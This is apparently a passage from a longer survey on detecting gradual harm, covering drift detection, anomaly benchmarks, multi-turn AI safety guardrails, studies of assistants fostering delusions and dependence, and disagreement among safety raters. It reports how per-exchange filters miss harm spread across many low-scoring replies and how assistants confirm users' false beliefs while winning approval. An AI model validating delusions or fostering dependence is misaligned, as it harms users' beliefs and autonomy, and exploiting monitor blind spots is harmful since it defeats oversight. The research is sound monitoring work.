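Without noise, a steady gap of 0.25 never produces an alarm. With noise, it produces one about every 142 samples, compared with every 940 when nothing is changing. Someone who counted the alarms could notice that they had become more frequent, but each one would look like a false alarm because the latest readings would barely differ from the recent average.

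A designer who expected this could lower k to 0.125 and raise h to 13. False alarms would stay about as rare as before, and the test would detect a steady gap of 0.25 after about 80 samples. But a drift ten times slower leaves a gap of only 0.025. For any window length and any k above zero, a slow enough drift keeps the gap below k. Keeping a fixed healthy reference alongside the rolling one would catch such a drift, though someone would have to work out which of its alarms were harmless.

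### When the monitored system adapts

Evidence of a change can also disappear because the monitored system adapts to it. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keeps learning from incoming data and replaces outdated trees. A CUSUM-type test added up the forest's errors. The test detected none of the 1,080 changes in simulated financial data because the forest recovered its accuracy before enough errors had built up. The same test detected 932 of the changes when it monitored a single tree that could not replace itself.

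In another simulation, larger changes were sometimes harder to detect. At one threshold, the test detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. A forest that did not replace its trees solved the detection problem, but its accuracy after a severe change was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. In the financial data, a better solution was to keep the adaptive forest and use a test that compares average errors in older and newer data, which detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes.

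A missed alarm may do little harm if the forest really has recovered. But here the forest counts as recovered when its predictions match the labels again, and the method assumes that each correct label arrives before the next prediction. If the labels leave out a harm, the forest can match them perfectly while the harm continues.

### Does CUSUM win on gradual drift?

CUSUM adds up small deviations, so it should do well on slow drift. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) predicted and tested this in *OOD-RL-Bench*. A trained policy controlled LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that fires its engines to land. Eight detectors, including CUSUM, learned what was normal from 30 fault-free runs. The researchers then tested them on 20 runs with each of nine kinds of fault.

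In the gradual-drift runs, which lasted at most 500 steps, the fault began at step 166. The simulator then exaggerated every change in the craft's position and motion by a factor that grew over 200 steps, imitating mechanical wear. Mittag and colleagues scored a detector by comparing its output on these runs with its output at the same steps of fault-free runs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

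PEDM was the best detector of gradual drift, with an AUROC of 0.869. It predicts the craft's next state from its current state and action, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of trouble. Mittag and colleagues don't report CUSUM's AUROC for gradual drift, but its average over all nine faults was 0.495, no better than chance.

One likely reason is that CUSUM compares readings with a steady average, which a landing doesn't have. The craft descends, slows down and touches the ground, so deviations can build up even when nothing is wrong. In fault-free runs, CUSUM's scores were higher late in the run than early on, with an AUROC of 0.637 between the two periods. The result also depends on which signal CUSUM adds up.

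The winning detector would have been a poor alarm, though. Its average delay on drift was 326 steps, where a run that ended without an alarm counted as 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out normal data, and drifting runs rarely exceeded that score before they ended. The fastest detector, which summarises trends and variation over a short window, took 81 steps and had an AUROC of 0.799.

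The benchmark results therefore contradict the prediction, but only for one simulator and one policy. Mittag and colleagues present the rankings as a worked example of the benchmark, not a general comparison of detectors. The drift they simulated also reached full strength within 200 steps, much faster than most mechanical wear develops.

### Telling a changed process from a faulty instrument

An alarm does not identify what has changed. A rising reading from a water tank could mean that the tank is filling or that the gauge is failing. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) models each reading as the sum of the true level, the gauge's error and noise. A true level that rises by 0.05 units per second produces the same pattern of readings as a gauge error that rises at that rate, so no test that uses only these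 readings can distinguish the two.

If the reading jumps faster than the pump can fill the tank, the gauge must be at fault. A slow drift in the reading could come from either the pump or the gauge, but a second sensor that measures the tank's rate of change can tell these apart. Adding up its readings gives a separate estimate of how far the level has moved, and the difference between this estimate and the change shown on the gauge grows steadily only if the gauge is drifting. Noise in the difference also grows, but only with the square root of time, so the drift eventually stands out.

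Klymenko tested this on 2,942 simulated events in a tank and a heated vessel, using several detectors and a fixed rule for identifying the cause. With one sensor, the method detected 207 gauge drifts but attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process. With the second sensor, it correctly identified 198 of 213.

Slow changes were also the hardest to detect. With one sensor, no detector responded to 61 events, 55 of which were slow changes in the process or the instrument. The method's CUSUM used an allowance of k = 0.5 and compared each reading with a prediction that followed earlier readings, much like a rolling average. By the paper's formulas, the gap between reading and prediction would settle at about 0.45, just below the allowance, for the slowest ramp tested (0.02 standard deviations per second).

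For comparison, Klymenko ran a CUSUM on the raw readings, with a reference that stayed fixed between alarms. It was better than the combined method at detecting process changes and caught all of them, including slow ones, but it raised 9.6 false alarms per hour, compared with 0.22 for the combined method.

Siegmund's approximation predicts at most about 0.4 false alarms per hour at that threshold (h = 8) with one reading per second. The formula assumes independent noise around a known average. In the simulation, the levels wandered slightly even without a fault, and the test estimated its reference average from only 40 readings. A threshold chosen from the formula alone could therefore produce far more false alarms than predicted.

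Klymenko designed both the method and the test events, so the tests may favour the method. It detected 96.3% of events in simulation but 80.8% in recordings from real equipment with artificial faults added, where false alarms rose to 3.6 per hour.

### Bearings that run until they fail

Run-to-failure recordings come closer to real slow damage. In *TPA-AD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the early life of seven bearings and tested them on the rest of each recording. Their own method creates artificial readings just outside the normal range, trains a network to separate these from the healthy readings, and then scores each new reading by its distance from the nearest healthy ones.

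The method's average AUROC was 0.967 across 11 tests, covering these seven bearings and four sets of known faults. Most of the alternatives also came close to the maximum on the bearings that ran to failure, so those tests barely distinguished good designs from bad ones. On one bearing, a version with random artificial readings had a slightly higher AUROC than the full method (0.991 versus 0.989). On a harder dataset of train-component faults, the random version scored 0.842, compared with 0.971 for the full method.

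Nobody had inspected the bearings to establish when their damage began. Wang and colleagues marked the onset automatically, at the point where vibration rose well above its early level and stayed there for at least three recordings. This rule put the onset at recording 49 of 161 for one bearing and recording 343 of 371 for another. The detectors used the same vibration data, so a high score shows that a detector agreed with the rule, not that it found the physical damage early.

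The onset labels also affected which data counted as normal. Wang and colleagues normally trained the detectors on the first 30 recordings of each bearing in the main dataset, but they used only the first 23 for one bearing because the rule put its onset at recording 24. So even a method that learns only from healthy data may need an estimate of when the damage began.

Wang and colleagues interpret their scores as departures from early life, not as estimates of remaining life, and they don't claim to locate the onset precisely. They chose the thresholds for some measures using the test labels, which they acknowledge gives an upper limit on performance. They didn't include CUSUM, so the study can't show whether a simpler test would have done as well. Unlike the methods that estimate hidden wear, a detector like this doesn't indicate how worn a bearing is.

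### Harm that looks normal

An unusual reading isn't necessarily harmful. When Klymenko tested the method on a real water-circulation rig, it raised 92 false alarms in the recordings with labelled faults and attributed 80 of them to the process. These were real changes in the rig's readings that the dataset didn't label as faults. A designer could use a detector's score as a cost in a CMDP, but this would penalize the learner for anything unfamiliar, including a safer way of working.

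Harmful readings aren't always unusual either. If a factory has always run its machines too hot, the recordings used as healthy examples include the overheating, and a detector trained on them will treat a machine at the correct temperature as the anomaly. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one fault replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier. Every delayed observation was itself normal, and the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.697.

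Harm in the training data also makes detectors less accurate. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025) trained a reconstruction detector on water-quality data with and without the known anomalies, which made up 1.43% of the training data. Including them reduced the correlation between the detector's alarms and the true labels from 0.760 to 0.631. A different training objective gave a higher correlation, 0.696, with the anomalies included. On credit-card data, where only 0.19% of the training records were anomalies, the correlation fell from 0.241 to 0.226, which was within the variation between repetitions.

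These datasets had labels that let the researchers remove the anomalies. Without labels, an operator can't easily remove them or measure how much the hidden harm has reduced accuracy.

### Benchmarks that need an onset

Measuring a detector's delay requires knowing when the change began. In a simulation, the researcher chooses that moment, but slow degradation often has no definite start. Minato and colleagues left one dataset of gradual change out of their evaluation because it had no discrete boundaries to match alarms against. Evaluations that exclude such datasets don't show how well detectors handle the slowest changes.

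Automatic labelling only partly solves the problem. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) used control charts, which raise an alarm when a running average leaves its normal range, to mark the start of a bearing fault. The charts detected the fault after 0.75 and 3.25 seconds on two vibration channels, but raised three false alarms on a third before the fault began. The researchers concluded that people still need to check the marked segments, though this takes far less work than labelling the whole recording.

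Some benchmarks are also too easy. Boggia and colleagues included a baseline that learned nothing and used the size of each reading as its anomaly score. On one dataset of computer-server measurements, the baseline's alarms had a correlation of 0.924 with the true labels, compared with 0.326 for an established neural network. A high score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a complex model has learned anything useful.

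Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of ADBench, a widely used collection of 57 datasets, in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*. They wrote a rule called Quantiles that counts how many of a reading's measurements fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. It had the second-best average rank among five methods, ahead of three established or recent ones, although the differences were not statistically significant.

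Quantiles cannot detect some obvious anomalies. If healthy readings form a ring, a point at the centre is unlike any of them, but Quantiles gives it a score of zero because it is average on every measurement. This weakness is hard to see in a ranking averaged over many different datasets.

Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications into scenarios by the features that affect detection, such as the type of anomaly, the type of data, and whether missed cases or false alarms matter more. Patient monitoring in intensive care, for example, must give immediate results and miss few emergencies. Researchers would work with experts in each field to define the scenarios and choose datasets and measures to match. They would also test each part of a detector separately, including how it prepares the data, to find out which part produced an improvement.

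They discuss the objections that this would split the field into small benchmarks that nobody can compare, and that researchers could pick whichever measure suited their own method. They accept that comparisons across scenarios would become harder, but argue that comparisons within each scenario would be more meaningful. To limit the number of scenarios, they would require each to cover a minimum number of applications and would consider merging those where algorithms perform alike. To address the second objection, they would base the measures on the application rather than the algorithm.

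The Quantiles result is good evidence that average rankings can hide serious weaknesses, but Röchner and colleagues don't test whether their scenarios would produce better detectors. Their list of features, which they describe as open to extension, leaves out how quickly an anomaly develops and whether anyone knows when it began, and a scenario for slow harm would need both. Röchner and colleagues note that experts in each field usually decide what counts as an anomaly, so for a worn bearing those experts would first have to agree on when ordinary wear became damage.

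## Harm from AI assistants that no single reply shows

Each of an AI assistant's replies can look normal while the conversation as a whole does harm. Suppose a user asks for help wording a message to a partner. The draft is polite and would pass any safety check. After a year of such requests, the user may no longer trust their own wording, even though no draft was worse than the first.

### Why checking single replies is not enough

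A typical safety filter gives each exchange a risk score and intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the cases that such a filter misses: the conversation as a whole is harmful, every exchange scores below the threshold, and a score that takes the history into account would exceed its own limit. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and 40 exchanges score 0.2 each, the filter allows all 40. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch them, but it would also catch many harmless exchanges.

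Signs of trouble can appear in only a few of a conversation's messages, so a reviewer who read one at random would usually miss them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), five annotators read 114 conversations between adults and companion chatbots, looking for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance. They found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. These behaviours are signs of reliance, not proof of harm, which was much less common and did not follow from any one of them.

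Some tests now use whole conversations for this reason. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives chatbots 589 histories from real conversations and measures whether they behave in ways linked to delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs grow over many exchanges. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

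### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

In the largest study of these patterns, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view.

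A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues measured **disempowerment potential**, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so the potential is always there, but the patient is harmed only if the doctor misuses that position.

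| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

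All three severe rates were below one in a thousand. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, with rates between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

A low rate can still add up to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000, or 1 in 1,300, with severe reality distortion potential. But this rate is per conversation, so it doesn't show how many users are affected. Someone who has three conversations a day has nearly 1,100 a year, so the rate could mean that most regular users have such a conversation every year or two, or equally that a small group has them every day. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which is the case because they looked at each conversation separately.

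In most conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user proposed a theory, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. The other two kinds usually stayed at about the same level while the user kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

### How the classifiers worked

A small language model first removed conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, its instructions were to consider the cumulative effect of the conversation, how often the problem occurred, how much was at stake and whether the user pushed back.

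The same model rated four "amplifying factors": treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when these factors were more severe. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's ratings matched that person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also can't measure how often people would disagree.

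Rating conversations one level too high or too low affects the rarest category most. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe, so if the model had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. The model could also have missed severe cases by rating them as moderate, and the first screening step removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The study is good evidence that these patterns exist and are uncommon, but the exact rates are uncertain.

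### Approval before and after users act

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users said they had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Such signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations in the main sample. Other users adopted a conspiracy theory and then ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. Such signs of reality distortion appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it.

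| Type of distortion | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs of real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Above average | Below average |

The drop in approval partly results from the method, because the classifiers treat regret as a sign that the distortion was real, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The drop for value judgements is especially weak evidence, because Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed example of that effect while developing the classifier or in the main sample.

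Even so, the pattern suggests a problem for training on approval. If a user approves a draft when they first read it, sends it, and regrets it that evening, a system that learns from the first reaction learns to write more such drafts. Collecting ratings later could correct this, as it did when simulated shoppers saw the results of their purchases. But it would not help a user who still believes the conspiracy theory, because that user is still satisfied.

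These ratings don't prove that approval training makes assistants more disempowering. The people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. For instance, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

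The team also tested a preference model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the preference model chose the best from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little as the sets grew. The model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not actively reward disempowerment but did little to discourage it.

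### What happened when people gave up AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured actual outcomes in a randomised experiment. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, 306 for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

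Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Both effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th, and a fall of 0.16 to the 44th.

The 14-day group also met more people in person and reported more social support. Their working time, emotional state and broader well-being did not change detectably. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent with it each day.

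Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the explanation is probably not that chatbots had replaced their friends. In written comments, 7.7% of the 14-day group described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes. When an assistant supplies a good recipe instead, the reply and the conversation are both harmless, but the user misses a phone call with a relative, which no filter can detect from the transcript.

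The design has several weaknesses:

- Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, which may have affected their answers.
- In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. By the follow-up, only 442 of the 625 people remained. If lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other, that could create a difference. An analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results at the end of the two weeks.
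- Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Effects much smaller than this that only just pass a significance test are often overestimates.
- Everyone had volunteered to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it heavily may have refused.

Other features of the design could make the measured effect too small. The comparison group also gave up AI for a day, and 19% of the people who finished the 14-day programme broke the rule at least once. The follow-up result is harder to interpret because the 14-day group reported still using AI less than the others, but the available usage logs showed no significant difference. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

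The experiment needs no failure label because the one-day group serves as the baseline. But it measures only an average effect over weeks of use and can't show which replies a developer should change.

### Users who report benefits

Many regular users believe that AI assistants make them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on video diaries and long interviews with 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They most often described feeling more able to shape their own lives. One parent had learned enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. A business owner kept using her chatbot after it failed to produce a presentation hours before a meeting with investors, because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult.

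A rating of disempowerment potential based only on a transcript could miss ways the chatbot helped the user. In these accounts, the people who reported the largest gains tended to have unstable lives and little support from others. One, whom the researchers call Angela, described her chatbot as an adviser and a "big sister" that had taken over the role of her best friend. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers might well flag her conversations for attachment and dependence. Yet Angela also credited the chatbot with helping her reverse prediabetes and get an abusive manager removed.

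The interviews can't establish that the benefits were real, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Several participants had the same worry, including one who had to stop himself asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The study also included only current users, so it missed anyone who had quit because AI made their life worse. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

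Zhao and colleagues' follow-up gives some reason for caution about these reports. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. People may therefore feel more capable both with AI and after a break from it, and neither study tested how capable they were.

It is also unclear whether heavy use amounts to addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review found that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. However, UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people had developed addictive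 patterns of use that affected their daily lives.

The evidence is too weak to settle whether chatbots cause addiction. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 22 empirical studies of dependence and related ideas, 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated them differently. The loneliness result doesn't depend on whether chatbots cause addiction, since people can lose contact with others without being addicted.

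### Carrying a risk score through a conversation

A guardrail can look for gradual harm by keeping a score that it updates after every exchange. Mishra and colleagues combine three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × D + 0.45 × I + 0.20 × R

D measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. I measures how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed so far, and it rises faster as the details about a person or organisation become more complete. R measures whether the assistant has become less likely to refuse requests over the last few exchanges, and is 0.5 if nothing has changed. The guardrail warns when the risk reaches 0.45.

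Early in a conversation, D and I might both be 0.3 and R 0.5, giving a risk of 0.34. If they later rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the risk is about 0.51 and the guardrail gives a warning, even if no single exchange would have triggered a filter. The warning could lead to a notice to the user, a stricter policy or a human review.

This simple sum performed poorly, so Mishra and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the three signals and five other measurements from each exchange, such as the length of the reply. They labelled every exchange with the verdict on the whole conversation, as RLSF does with segments of a run, but gave later exchanges more weight. The table gives each method's AUROC.

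| Method | Test conversations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, standard weights | Artificial | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | Artificial | 0.78 |
| Learned network | Written by people | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety model | Written by people | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, a general safety model | Written by people | 0.997 |

Qwen3Guard did best by reading the full transcript, so an operator who can run it that way may not need a separate running score. The learned network takes less compute and updates its estimate after each exchange.

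The scores on human-written conversations may overstate performance. The 750 harmful conversations came from one collection and the 222 ordinary ones from another, so a model could partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Each conversation had only three user messages, whereas many of the worrying conversations with Claude had dozens or hundreds of exchanges. When Mishra and colleagues left one type of harm out of training and tested the network on it, the average AUROC was only 0.647.

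Their guardrail is designed to detect users who are trying to misuse an assistant, so its signals would be of little use for detecting a user who is becoming dependent. A version for that purpose could track how often the user asks the assistant to make a decision or how often the assistant confirms a doubtful belief. Language models can already detect some relevant behaviours. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, recent open models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 signs of overreliance in at least one set-up, though the examples of some signs came from too few users to show whether this would hold more widely.

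To catch harm that develops over months, the score would also have to carry over from one conversation to the next. A CUSUM could add up small increases in a user's reliance, but the operator would have to keep a sensitive record of each user. Someone who relied heavily on the assistant from the first day would have no healthy period to compare with. People would have to label long histories to train and test the score, and psychiatrists with a shared rubric could not agree even on single replies.

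## When people disagree about what counts as harm

Labels for slow harm have to come from people, and people often disagree even about a single reply. How a developer should respond depends on why they disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three sources of disagreement:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
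| Operational failure | A rater who should judge only the chatbot's reply also judges the user's message | Train raters better and check their work |
| Policy ambiguity | A rule bans "offensive language" without saying whether a quotation in a lesson counts | Clarify the rule |
| Value pluralism | Raters understand the rule and the reply in the same way but differ on what is harmful | Decide how to take the different views into account |

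They accept that ambiguity and values overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

### The DICES conversations

Comparing raters requires many ratings of the same item, but most safety datasets have only three to five per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an exception that researchers still use. In one part, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

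Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. About 33% of the remaining ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues said it would take more work to distinguish sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions.

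### Working out each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues tried to make that distinction using the DICES ratings. They inferred each rater's rules from the labels, because asking raters for their reasons is expensive and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. An algorithm then looked for combinations of concepts that predicted each rater's "unsafe" labels. A conversation that matches any of these combinations counts as unsafe, and all others count as safe.

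The team first tested the method on two other datasets, with five language models as raters. The inferred rules matched 71% to 83% of the models' verdicts. In another test, the team told one simulated rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules showed the difference.

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules inferred from the expert labels. Some raters had flagged conversations because the user's message was harmful. This was an operational failure, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others had flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The team classed both cases as policy ambiguity because the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

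To look for differences in values, the researchers inferred rules from the majority vote within each demographic group. Millennials' votes produced a rule against kind replies that change the subject after a user makes a false claim, but older raters' votes did not. In one such conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied by talking about the wonders of nature and asking about Mount Everest.

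The sources of disagreement are hard to separate in this example. The study classified disagreement about changing the subject as ambiguity when it was between individuals, but as value pluralism when it was between age groups. The age groups may have different values, but they may also have read an unclear instruction differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why.

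The analysis emphasises raters who were stricter than the experts, because it looks for extra rules and a rule can only mark a conversation as unsafe. In the majority votes, however, the crowd was far more often more lenient than the experts. The paper describes the data as ratings from all 123 people. If that includes the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, some of the apparent differences may come from careless rating.

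### Reading an agreement score

The percentage of items on which two raters agree can be misleading when almost every item gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and a human annotator agreed 86.8% of the time on whether a counselling dialogue was harmful, but kappa was only 0.327. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so their agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

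The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health used five-point scales, for which researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the overall ICC was 0.27, where 1 would mean that the psychiatrists always gave a reply the same score. This means that 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

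Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC to 0.53. By the same formula, averaging the scores of nine similar psychiatrists would raise it above 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. But adding psychiatrists would only make the average repeatable. Another panel with the same mix of views would reach the same compromise, even if nobody on either panel agreed with it.

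The ICC can also be low because the replies are very similar in quality. If all the replies were equally good, the ICC would be zero even if the raters differed only slightly. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by about half a point on average, which is less disagreement than an ICC of 0.27 might suggest.

### Why three psychiatrists disagreed

The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately rated the replies from four language models. They scored eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply explained the chatbot's limits.

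The paper names suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics. The psychiatrists' scores for replies about them deviated by 0.60 and 0.57 points on average, but in its own figures, scores for replies that might reinforce hallucinations deviated marginally more than those for replies about suicide. Scores for replies about ADHD deviated least, by 0.46 points. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

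In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make them leave the chat. Expert C asked whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances.

The experts agreed least about how well replies explained the chatbot's limits, with an ICC of 0.09. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot cannot know who is reading or what help they have. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave 92% of the replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4.

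Krippendorff's alpha, which compares disagreement about the same reply with disagreement between ratings paired at random, was −0.20 for this factor. The negative value means that the psychiatrists' ratings of the same reply differed more than randomly paired ratings did.

The researchers argue that more discussion could not resolve these differences, because someone would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. The interviews support this, but part of the dispute seems to come from an unclear policy. A rubric that stated whether a reply must disclose that an AI wrote it would probably raise agreement on that factor, though its writer would have to choose between Expert A's standard and Expert C's.

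Some of the evidence for a consistent philosophy is also unclear. The rubric defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but the paper interprets Expert C's high scores for harm as a sign that Expert C saw more harm. If 5 did mean best, Expert C saw the least harm of the three. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistently each would score the same reply.

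The psychiatrists also had to guess at a reply's later effects. Expert A pointed out that reassurance might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Two psychiatrists with the same values could disagree about how likely that delay is, or compare the reply with different baselines, such as no help or a visit to a clinician. Follow-up data could settle whether reassurance delays treatment, but not how to weigh that delay against the comfort it gives now.

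### Disagreements about degree

Raters can also agree that a request is somewhat worrying but place it at slightly different points on a scale. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students rate requests to a chatbot as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The team had chosen requests that were difficult for an automatic classifier. On the 225 requests that more than one student rated, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

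However, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are next to each other on the scale but have opposite consequences for a filter. When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to safe or harmful, kappa was only 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means the students disagreed in roughly 22% of comparisons.

Giving partial credit for near misses may not change an agreement score much. In *IndicSafe* (2026), it raised the kappa between a language model and human annotators only from 0.64 to 0.67. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the differences to borderline cases, but such a small rise suggests that these cases don't explain most of the disagreement.

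Ferrao and colleagues also asked each student to write one sentence about what the user wanted. When two raters disagree, these sentences can show whether they understood the request differently or only judged it differently. The sentences also improved the trained model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that missed harms and false alarms both lower. Training on the students' labels instead of the dataset's original labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the sentences raised it to 0.822.

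### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group in which 10% flag a certain reply, and 20% belong to a group in which 90% flag it. Overall, 26% of raters flag the reply (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%), so a majority vote labels it safe. The learner gets the same label for this reply as for one that nobody flagged.

Adding raters makes this worse. If five randomly chosen raters vote on each reply of this kind, the majority will flag about 11% of the replies, but with 101 raters it will flag almost none. In a larger panel, the share of raters who flag a reply is usually closer to 26%, so they are outvoted more often.

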